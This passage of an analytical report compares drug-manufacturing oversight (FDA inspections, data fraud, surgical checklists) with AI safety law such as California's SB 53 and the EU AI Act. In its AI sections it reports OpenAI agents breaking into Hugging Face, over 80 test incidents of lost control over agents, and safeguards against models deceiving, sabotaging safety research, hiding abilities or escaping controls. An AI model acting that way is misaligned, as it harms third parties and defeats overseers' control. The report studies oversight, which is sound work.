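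A penalty that leaves the drug on the market would avoid this problem. Thakur wants prosecutors to bring criminal cases against companies that fabricate data or destroy records. He also wants each foreign manufacturer to have an officer who lives in the United States and is accountable for quality, so that American courts have jurisdiction over someone. Besides Ranbaxy, he knows of only one Indian drug company that has paid a fine for this kind of conduct in the past two decades. It paid $50 million for destroying quality records. However, criminal cases take years, and much of the evidence is abroad.

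Regulators have also responded differently to the same allegations. After a whistleblower accused GVK Biosciences of fabricating trial data, European authorities canceled the marketing authorizations of more than 700 generic drugs, according to Thakur. The FDA sent inspectors but, as far as he knows, took no action. He treats this as leniency, though the FDA's inspectors may have found less than European inspectors did.

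### Buyers who cannot see quality

Ball argues that customers do not punish poor quality in generic drugs, although they do in many other industries without a regulator's help. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it easier to sell cheap copies of approved drugs, on the assumption that a copy of a safe design would also be safe. But one company may use trained staff, accurate instruments and good ingredients, while another making the same drug saves money on all three. Pharmacists, insurers and patients can compare the prices of the two products but not their quality.

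The careful company therefore pays more to make its drug but cannot charge more for it. Ball expects a race to the bottom, in which manufacturers look for the cheapest workers, equipment, suppliers and locations. Customers add almost nothing to L, so nearly all of it must come from the regulator. Low prices also make it harder to cover c. Thakur cites a 2023 study which found that pharmacies paid under $1.50 for a month's supply of many popular generics.

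Some information about quality is public, because the FDA publishes warning letters and import alerts. But it is hard to connect a letter about a plant to a bottle on a shelf, since the agency treats the place of manufacture as confidential. Ball and his colleagues matched many drugs to plants by processing a large database of drug labels. A big purchaser could probably do the same, but a patient at a pharmacy counter could not.

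Ball's remedy is to print the country of manufacture and a quality rating of one to five stars on the label. The FDA already has risk scores for plants and drugs that could be used for the ratings. He and his colleagues tested the idea on thousands of consumers and pharmacists. The experiment had not been peer reviewed when he testified in September 2025. With only the country on the label, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones. When the label also had stars, they preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada.

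Thakur calls quality grades counterproductive. He argues that patients rarely choose their generic manufacturer, because pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers, decide which products are covered. A patient who received a two-star drug might only lose confidence in it. Thakur would rather make large purchasers test samples of drugs from countries with a pattern of data fraud. This is a real limitation of the experiment, which tested the preferences of people who often have little choice. His objection is weaker against giving ratings to large purchasers, which Ball also wants to do.

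If ratings relied on inspections, a plant that hid its faults during an announced visit could also earn five stars. Testing purchased samples would avoid this but miss problems in batches that nobody sampled.

### Two warning letters 14 years apart

Thakur told the senators that little had changed since he reported Ranbaxy. As evidence, he compared an FDA warning letter sent to Ranbaxy in December 2009 with one sent in November 2023 to Intas, an Indian maker of cancer drugs. In the first, the FDA accused Ranbaxy of discarding a laboratory result that failed the specification and replacing it with another. In the second, it accused Intas of an "egregious pattern of altering and recording defect counts". Thakur concluded that the FDA's actions between 2009 and 2024 did not seem to have had their intended deterrent effect.

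The letters concern different companies. One is about a measurement of the drug in a sample, and the other is about the number of defects staff counted. In both cases, though, someone allegedly replaced an unwelcome result with a better one, so the comparison shows that this kind of falsification persisted through 14 years of enforcement.

Comparing an old FDA letter with a new one cannot show whether falsification became rarer. Even if the share of Indian plants that falsify records had fallen from 40% to 10%, almost 60 of the country's roughly 590 registered plants would still be doing it, and the FDA would catch some of them and send new letters. The comparison also cannot show what would have happened without enforcement, when falsification might have been much more common.

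A proper test would follow plants before and after a penalty, compare them with similar plants that were not penalized, and use the same kind of inspection throughout. The forgeries that investigators found at a Ranbaxy plant less than eight months after the guilty plea are stronger evidence than the pair of letters, because they involve the same company after a known punishment. However, the company paid and prosecutors charged no executives, so the people who decided what went into the records may have expected no punishment themselves.

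### Fines for AI developers

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A large developer can incur the penalty by failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a prohibited statement, such as a misleading one about whether it is complying with that framework.

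The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even if California caught every violation, a single fine would deter only shortcuts worth less than $1 million, and delaying a major model by a few weeks could cost far more. Several violations would raise the total, and a company could also lose customers and staff if a court found that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost liability provisions and that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it.

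The chance of detection is also uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

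The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model, so withholding records also risks a fine. These powers are four months old, and the Commission was still asking companies questions in late November.

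| | Largest financial penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No penalty announced |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus restitution and surrender of profits | Lawsuit against OpenAI pending |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information, but apparently no fines on model providers |
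| White House accord | None | Not applicable |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove the obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

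OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model rated High. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without some of them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the allegedly missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. These safeguards address misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

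The dispute was about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column for the risks at each level of ability and another for the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes the danger that hackers could carry out many more attacks and the danger that a model could escape the company's controls. The framework says such an escape could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

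OpenAI argued that the condition in the risk column also limited the safeguard, so the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with both High cybersecurity skills and long-range autonomy. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

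Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had relied on substitute tests and internal experts' judgment, and conceded it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

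The Midas Project has the better case on the text alone. The safeguards column contains no exception, and a reader would normally expect a requirement's conditions to appear beside it. A separate table also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High abilities in any of the main risk categories. But that sentence appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it also applies only to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading of the first table makes some sense, because misalignment safeguards address the danger of a model escaping more than the danger from outside hackers. The requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment, so whether OpenAI breached it would also depend partly on how widely its own staff used the model, which a public release does not reveal.

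OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two judgments, which the framework allowed. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out. When it could not measure autonomy directly, it accepted substitute tests as sufficient evidence that the model fell short.

In February, Bonta's office would not say whether it was investigating. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

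### California's lawsuit over the July attack

Bonta announced an investigation in September into a later and more serious event, the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

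On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the conduct SB 53 prohibits. No court has ruled on these allegations.

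Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Not disclosing some of the others may have been lawful, since SB 53 requires reports only of critical incidents and California considered even the Hugging Face attack below that threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

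California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted every user whom a misleading statement had reached, the penalty could be far larger. The suit also asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. Those orders could cost the company much more than the fines, but it is too early to know whether the state will get them.

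The investigation has also shown that it is much harder for California than for the FDA to see a company's records. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An FDA investigator could ask for a plant's test data on the laboratory floor.

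### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for failing to make a strong one. Each precise commitment therefore adds a possible violation for the Attorney General to pursue, while a vague one is hard to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also abandon an existing commitment by publishing a new policy.

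A second accusation against OpenAI shows the risk of making specific commitments. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September, did not include these tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations.

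OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but anyone can see that the system cards omit them, so this accusation is much easier to check than the one in February. The Midas Project would have had little to check if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control.

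Defenders of the law can reply that vague frameworks also attract criticism. Ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version better but "underspecified", and not much of a commitment. In February, OpenAI also had to defend its ambiguous wording in the national press. The framework it published three months later set out numbered tiers and gave loss of control its own category. Criticism may have encouraged these changes, but so may the legal requirements. The company then left the tiers out of its system cards.

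Criticism probably discourages the emptiest safety frameworks, especially at companies that want a reputation for safety. It is a weak substitute for a fine because it does little damage and a company can wait for it to pass. Regulators could make vagueness much less useful to companies by setting minimum commitments themselves, as pharmacopoeias set limits for tablets. Courts often interpret ambiguous insurance policies against the insurers that wrote them. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, unclear wording would become a legal risk for developers, though a company could still avoid that risk by clearly promising to do almost nothing.

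## Effects on product safety

Honest records, informative tests, independent checks and severe penalties matter only if they make products safer. No country has run its drug market without documentation rules as an experiment, so researchers have instead compared injuries from drugs made in different places, studied shortages after poor inspection results, and compared surgical deaths before and after hospitals adopted a safety checklist.

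### Generic drugs from India and the United States

In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared reports of serious harm from generic drugs made in different countries. They used drug labels to trace each drug to its plant, then used its FDA approval number to find reports about it in the agency's database of adverse events, which are medical problems reported after taking a drug. They kept only serious reports, in which a patient went to the hospital, became disabled or died.

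The researchers compared drugs only if they had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route into the body. A heart tablet from India, for example, could be matched with an American tablet containing the same ingredient, but not with an injection. The matching matters because people on heart drugs end up in the hospital more often than people on allergy pills, regardless of the manufacturer. Since matched drugs have equivalent designs, Ball, one of the researchers, argues that manufacturing is the most reasonable explanation for any large difference in harm.

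*Imported generic drugs come with greater risks* describes a sample of 2,443 drugs, 1,284 from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones. India made 93% of the first group, and the United States made 81% of the second (Counterview, 2025). According to the Kelley School of Business, the Indian drugs had 54% more serious adverse events after the researchers accounted for sales volume and other factors. Older generics explained the whole difference. This fits the argument that buyers cannot see quality, since years of price competition give makers of old drugs the most reason to cut costs.

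The main weakness is that the database counts reports, and many injuries never lead to one. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = patients treated × rate of serious harm × share of harm that someone reports

The researchers adjusted for sales as a proxy for the number of patients, but they could not separate the rate of serious events from the share of those events that people reported. If people reported 10% of serious events for American drugs and 15.4% for Indian drugs, the adjusted number of reports would be 54% higher for Indian drugs even if the drugs were equally safe.

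The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large drug makers, raised this and other objections, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study* (2025). The database can contain several reports of one event, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the problem. The alliance also pointed out that companies must file reports under a drug's approval number, whichever plant made the drug. If one approval covers plants in two countries, a report may not show which plant made the patient's tablets. The FDA's *FYs 2013 - 2017 Regulatory Science Report* lists patients' perceptions and differences in formulation and manufacturing among the possible reasons for reports about generics.

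Ball accepts that the data are imperfect but argues that the errors should be unrelated to where a drug was made. Such errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. This argument is fairly convincing for reports from patients and doctors, who rarely know which plant made a drug. It is less convincing for reports from manufacturers, who do know and who file many of the reports, as Thakur told ThePrint. Some manufacturers may report more diligently than others. But a company that neglects quality might also neglect reporting, in which case the true difference would be larger than 54%.

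The age pattern is some evidence against a pure reporting effect, because if Indian companies habitually reported more events, the excess should also appear for newer drugs. Manufacturing is therefore a plausible cause of much of the difference, though the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The figure is also relative, so it doesn't show how often either group of drugs harms people.

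Both groups of plants sell to American patients and face the same written manufacturing rules. The Indian alliance stressed that the FDA's approval standards are the same in both countries. If the difference in harm is real, identical documentation requirements did not make the products equally safe. Something else must explain the difference, such as training, suppliers, or inspections, which were generally unannounced at American plants but came with weeks of notice at Indian plants.

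Documentation rules could still make drugs safer despite this finding. If they halved the rate of serious harm in both countries, the rate for Indian drugs would still be 54% higher, just as it would be if the rules had no effect.

Ball's team also compared Indian plants that had advance notice with similar American plants that did not, and again found more serious adverse events for the Indian plants. That comparison cannot separate the effects of notice and location, because the two groups of plants differed in both. The team's comparison of inspection results at the same Indian plants avoids that problem, but it measures violations, not harm to patients.

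### Shortages after bad inspections

Stricter enforcement could harm patients if it shuts down plants that make essential drugs. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2016) studied shortages from 2012 to 2014 of sterile injectable drugs for infections and heart disease. Shortages were strongly associated with at least one of a drug's manufacturers having received a warning letter for serious violations of manufacturing rules. Earlier GAO work had traced many shortages to companies that slowed or stopped production to fix quality problems.

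An association like this can arise even if enforcement never causes a shortage. A plant with worn equipment and poor controls is more likely to fail an inspection and to ruin batches. The GAO's findings fit this explanation, since seven plants linked to widespread shortages had all shown signs of compliance problems before they received warning letters. The type of drug may also contribute to shortages. USC Schaeffer Center (2025) notes that older, low-margin drugs that are hard to make, mostly injectables, tend to have more shortages.

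In *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, Iris Wang, Gopesh Anand and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an inspection result on drug shortages from the effect of the plant's condition. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on something that changes the inspection result but has no other connection to shortages. For example, a plant might be assigned an unusually strict investigator by chance. If two plants are equally bad but only one gets the strict investigator, any later difference in shortages is probably due to the inspection result.

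*Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (Koon, 2025) describes a study that combined 20 years of FDA inspection data with University of Utah shortage records. Plants were 96.4% less likely to have a shortage in the 12 months after the worst inspection outcome, Official Action Indicated (OAI), and 77.2% less likely after the middle outcome. If a plant's chance of a shortage were otherwise 10%, it would be about 0.4% after an OAI and 2.3% after the middle outcome. Wang's explanation is that plants usually fix their production process once a quality problem is exposed, so they lose fewer batches later.

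That is a very large effect for one inspection result, and the method assumes that the instrument is related to shortages only through that result, which data cannot fully confirm. If strict investigators tended to go to plants with plentiful spare stock, for instance, the estimate would be wrong. The method also measures the effect only on borderline plants, whose result depended on which investigator they got. It leaves out the worst plants, which would get an OAI from almost any investigator and are the most likely to have to stop production altogether.

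The GAO looked at warning letters and two classes of injectables over three years, while Wang and colleagues looked at OAI results over a much longer period. Their work is a good reason not to treat the association the GAO found as proof that enforcement causes shortages, but it is weaker evidence that the FDA could ban imports from any large supplier without patients losing a drug they need.

A shortage is also only one kind of harm, since a dishonest plant can ship plenty of bad tablets on time. If the effect is real, it suggests that bad inspection results lead plants to repair equipment and processes as well as files, because better paperwork alone would not produce more usable batches. But it is an effect of inspection rather than of requiring records, because plants had the same duty to keep records whatever result they received.

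### When inspectors stopped coming

In March 2020 the FDA largely paused its visits to drug plants, while the manufacturing rules stayed in force. According to Van Arnum's *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*, the agency instead read inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusted and assessed information that plants sent in. For many plants, the FDA relied on these documents without visiting the plant itself.

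Emily Cuddy, David Ridley and Yao Lu studied FDA inspections from 2012 through 2022, grouping the data by month and, for foreign plants, by region. The data covered routine inspections, inspections prompted by a specific concern and inspections connected with drug approvals, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2023). By 2022, inspections had fallen by 79% at foreign plants and 35% at American plants, according to Axios' *Study finds sharp drop in FDA inspections since pandemic began* (2023). The longer a plant had gone without an inspection, the worse its compliance tended to be, according to RAPS.

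The alliance of Indian drug makers has said much the same about its own industry. Its secretary general, Sudarshan Jain, told ThePrint that a rise in OAI results after the pandemic was partly due to "some complacency" (*Indian pharmas improved USFDA compliance, but cases of contamination grew 2014-2024*). Trade groups rarely volunteer such admissions, which makes the statement more credible.

Faults could also build up between inspections without any complacency. Suppose a sound plant has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious fault, and repairs the fault only after an inspector finds it. After one year, 5% of such plants would have a fault, and after three years 14% would, even if their managers were trying as hard as ever. Inspections would then work by finding faults, even if fear of the next visit changed no one's behavior.

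The FDA's choice of which plants to inspect first also complicates the result. It did not resume lower-priority visits until 2022, so the plants it inspected before then were not typical. If it started with plants it suspected of having problems, the delay would look more harmful than it was. But the plants with the longest gaps between inspections may have been ones the FDA considered safe, which would hide some of the harm.

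The pause is still informative because the written rules stayed in force while inspections became rare. Compliance seems to have suffered, which suggests that the duty to keep records was not enough to maintain it without regular inspections. But Cuddy and colleagues measured compliance with manufacturing rules, and a violation does not always harm a patient.

### The improvement at Indian plants

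Inspection results at Indian plants seem to have improved over the past decade. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), a news digest, reports that the share of inspections classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI) fell from 12% in 2015 to 8% in 2025, while the global share rose from 9% to 13%. The headline mentions side effects, but these figures cover only inspection results.

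The digest does not give the number of inspections. A report by the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance and the consultancy McKinsey, cited by ThePrint, gives the number for slightly different years. CareEdge Ratings, a credit rating agency, published another count based on FDA data.

| Source | Earlier OAI share | Later OAI share |
|---|---|---|
| Vision IAS, India | 12% in 2015 | 8% in 2025 |
| Alliance and McKinsey, India | 23% of 109 inspections in 2014 | 11% of 166 in 2024 |
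| CareEdge Ratings, India | 14% in 2022 | 7% in 2024 |
| Alliance and McKinsey, worldwide | 6% of 1,840 inspections in 2014 | 14% of 940 in 2024 |

The sources put the Indian share in 2024 at either 11% or 7%, possibly because they counted different types of inspection or used results from different dates. All three show a decline, but its size depends heavily on the starting year. If the 2014 and 2015 figures are comparable, the share fell by 11 points in one year and by four points over the next ten years.

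The smaller decline, from 12% to 8%, could be chance. If the FDA made about 110 inspections in 2015 and 170 in 2025, those rates would mean roughly 13 and 14 OAI results. Rates based on so few results often change that much from one year to another, even if nothing else has changed. The fall from 23% to 11% is harder to dismiss as chance, because bad results would have fallen from about 25 to 18 while the number of inspections grew by about half.

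Better preparation could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. Indian companies have had years to study what investigators cite, and many could prepare for announced visits. But nearly half of the inspections by the FDA's India office in fiscal 2025 were unannounced. If surprise visits multiply the odds of an OAI by 3.5, as Ball's team estimated, an overall OAI share of 8% would imply about 4% for announced visits and 13% for surprise ones. The FDA was also testing short-notice inspections in India in 2014 and 2015, so surprise visits affected both periods being compared.

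The FDA may also have changed which plants it visited. The alliance's figures imply that OAI results worldwide rose from about 110 in 2014 to 132 in 2024, even though the FDA did barely half as many inspections in 2024. A rise like this would be expected if the agency had concentrated on suspicious plants. Inspections in India grew over the same period, perhaps because the FDA was reaching more ordinary plants there. India's improvement relative to the rest of the world could therefore partly reflect how the agency chose which plants to inspect.

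ThePrint reports that the alliance's study found progress in training and core processes. But inspectors' observations about contamination and sterile technique, a category that also included missing written procedures, grew by 25%, and those about sanitary conditions grew by 19%. Plants may have found it easier to improve training than to rebuild old facilities. Inspectors have also been paying more attention to contamination, according to Vision IAS, so they may be finding more of the problems that already existed.

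Some real improvement seems likely, particularly since 2014. Vision IAS reports that about 80% of OAI results come from smaller firms, so the larger companies may have improved most. The adverse-event study does not show whether patients are better off. Thakur told ThePrint that the study roughly covered one of the industry's worst periods. Repeating its matched comparison for recent years would show whether the difference in reported harm has shrunk along with the violations.

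### A checklist in the operating room

Surgery offers a more direct test, because hospitals introduced a safety document where they had not used one before. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including hospitals in Seattle, London and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania.

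The team reads the list aloud three times. Before anesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team checks whether the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete.

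Between October 2007 and September 2008, the researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the list and 3,955 afterward. They counted deaths and major complications in the hospital for up to 30 days after surgery.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with a complication | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Antibiotics given properly | 56% | 83% |
| All six measured safety steps done | 34% | 57% |

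The improvements in deaths and complications were statistically significant, and remained so when the researchers left out any one hospital. But the sheet of paper was not the only change. Each hospital had a local leader, support from management and a report on its own weaknesses. Staff received training, and the main researchers visited every site. Three hospitals also changed where they gave antibiotics.

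One hospital's results make the cause harder to identify. Its staff completed all six measured steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the list, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The six steps cannot explain that drop, but the new team briefings might, since the list also required introductions and a discussion of risks. Something else that changed at the hospital during those months might also explain it.

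The study had no comparison hospitals that continued without the list, so it could not directly rule out other changes as the cause of the improvement. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but surgeons without an observer still knew about the study. The researchers thought a general trend was unlikely because the project took less than a year and a large American surgical program had seen no similar improvement in 2007.

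Ontario then tried the list on a much larger scale. The province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and the hospitals reported near-universal use. Urbach and co-authors (2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterward. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study included 109,341 patients before adoption and more than 106,000 after.

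The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before the list was introduced and 0.65% after, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the data were compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but not with the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

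One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. A hospital's own report of near-perfect use doesn't rule this out, because a nurse can tick "team introduced" whether or not anyone spoke. Ontario's hospitals also had less training and outside support than the eight pilot hospitals. The researchers had chosen pilot sites whose managers agreed to back the project.

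Ontario also had less room to improve, because its death rate before the list was already lower than the pilot hospitals' rate afterward. In the pilot's four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. Most of the convincing evidence on deaths came from the lower-income hospitals, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. The original study may also have overestimated the benefit, as small studies without a comparison group often do.

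Later results elsewhere were mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopedic operations in which deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an American study of 6,935 patients, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths did not improve. Both programs included training, so training alone does not guarantee the original study's results.

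The surgical checklist probably helps where it makes a team do something useful that it was not already doing, such as giving antibiotics on time. A requirement to report that staff used the checklist is a weaker intervention, and Ontario's results give little reason to expect a large benefit from it. Drug records also differ from a checklist because a surgeon hears the checklist while there is still time to act, but people may not read a validation report until long after the test.

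### What would isolate a documentation rule

None of these studies isolates the effect of a documentation rule on safety, because none changed the rule alone and then measured harm.

| Study | What differed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues | Country of manufacture, along with costs, suppliers and inspection notice | Reports of serious harm |
| Wang and colleagues | Inspection result | Drug shortages |
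| Cuddy and colleagues | Time since the last inspection | Compliance |
| Indian trend | Year, along with the FDA's choice of plants and notice | Inspection results |
| Haynes and colleagues | Checklist, training, feedback and outside attention | Deaths and complications |
| Urbach and co-authors | Checklist adoption under a public reporting duty | Deaths and complications |

The experiments on oversight also didn't test the effect of requiring records. The FDA's surprise visits changed how much notice plants got, and the Gujarat reform changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, but the plants in both already had to produce records or audits. Ontario comes closest to testing a mandate, but its hospitals adopted the checklist and came under the reporting duty at around the same time, and both applied to every hospital in the province.

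Regulators usually change their rules for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. In 2003, for example, the FDA stopped enforcing its audit-trail requirement for electronic records at every plant. A regulator about to tighten its rules, as European officials are with their guidance on computerized systems, could instead randomly choose which plants must keep more complete records first and which have another two years.

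Inspectors would have to visit both groups equally often and with the same notice, or the experiment would measure the effects of inspection as well as record-keeping. The outcome data would also have to come from outside the plants' own records, because better records might reveal more faults and make an improving plant look worse. A laboratory could buy the drugs from pharmacies and test their strength, purity and dissolution without knowing which group each plant was in.

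Suppose 10% of samples from plants under the old rules failed, and the new records cut that to 7%. The laboratory would need about 1,400 independent samples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 plants in each group, that is about five samples per plant. In practice the laboratory would need more, because drugs from the same plant tend to have the same faults.

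The regulator could also randomly assign half the plants in each group to surprise inspections. If complete records improved the drugs only at plants that got surprise visits, that would be strong evidence that records need a credible check to work. If records helped equally at both kinds of plant, it would be much more plausible that writing things down improves the work itself. Some plants would probably adopt the new system before they had to, especially if their company had plants in both groups, so the lottery should assign whole companies.

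## Which documentation duties have changed AI laboratories

California's SB 53 took effect for every large developer on the same day, and several of them had been publishing frameworks and system cards for years. Researchers therefore can't compare developers randomly assigned to comply earlier with those assigned to comply later. The evidence on what these duties achieve comes instead from individual decisions, such as a cancelled launch, and from studies that score what companies publish. Those scores are hard to interpret because a company can raise its score by running more tests or just by describing tests it had already run.

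The table ranks five duties by how good the evidence is that each has changed what laboratories do.

| Duty | What it should make a developer do | Change in what developers publish | Change in what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Add safeguards, or wait, when a test crosses a threshold | Clear | Several cases, but under frameworks older than the law |
| Publish a report at release | Finish the tests first and hold back a model that fails | Probable | One cancelled launch, with no established link to the duty |
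| Report incidents | Watch for incidents and warn the people affected | Small, because the best-known incidents fell outside the law | New monitoring, which followed an attack that the law did not cover |
| Submit internal risk assessments | Test a model before staff use it widely | Not visible, because the summaries are confidential | No clear case |
| Disclose the role of outside evaluators | Give outsiders earlier and fuller access | Some, mostly before the law | No clear case |

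### Frameworks

A framework should commit a developer in advance to adding specific safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous ability, or to waiting until it can add them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place.

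In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection against theft of the model and against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold in its framework, but the company could not rule it out. OpenAI used the same reasoning in February 2026 when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking.

In each case a written threshold seems to have affected how the company treated a model. But Anthropic first published its framework in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, and OpenAI's thresholds also predate the law. The cases are therefore better evidence for writing thresholds down than for legally requiring companies to do so. The law may still make ignoring a threshold riskier, since breaking a published framework is now a violation. That effect would be hard for outsiders to observe, because they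 would need to know which shortcuts a company had decided against.

The Astra pause may have had another cause. OpenAI announced it only weeks after two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and a company might slow down after that even without a threshold. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article also reports a more cynical reading by a Business Insider journalist, who noted that OpenAI can advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down.

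The effect of California's SB 53 on documents is clearer. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI's new governance framework of May 2026 describes how the company reduces risks as the act defines them. So SB 53 led OpenAI to write a new document, although its later system cards left out the risk tiers the framework promised.

A company can also fall short of a public promise without outsiders noticing. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team created to prevent AI from disempowering humanity or driving it extinct. The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2%, at most a tenth of what was promised, and on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. An outsider would have needed the company's internal records of who used its computers to catch the shortfall at the time.

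### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

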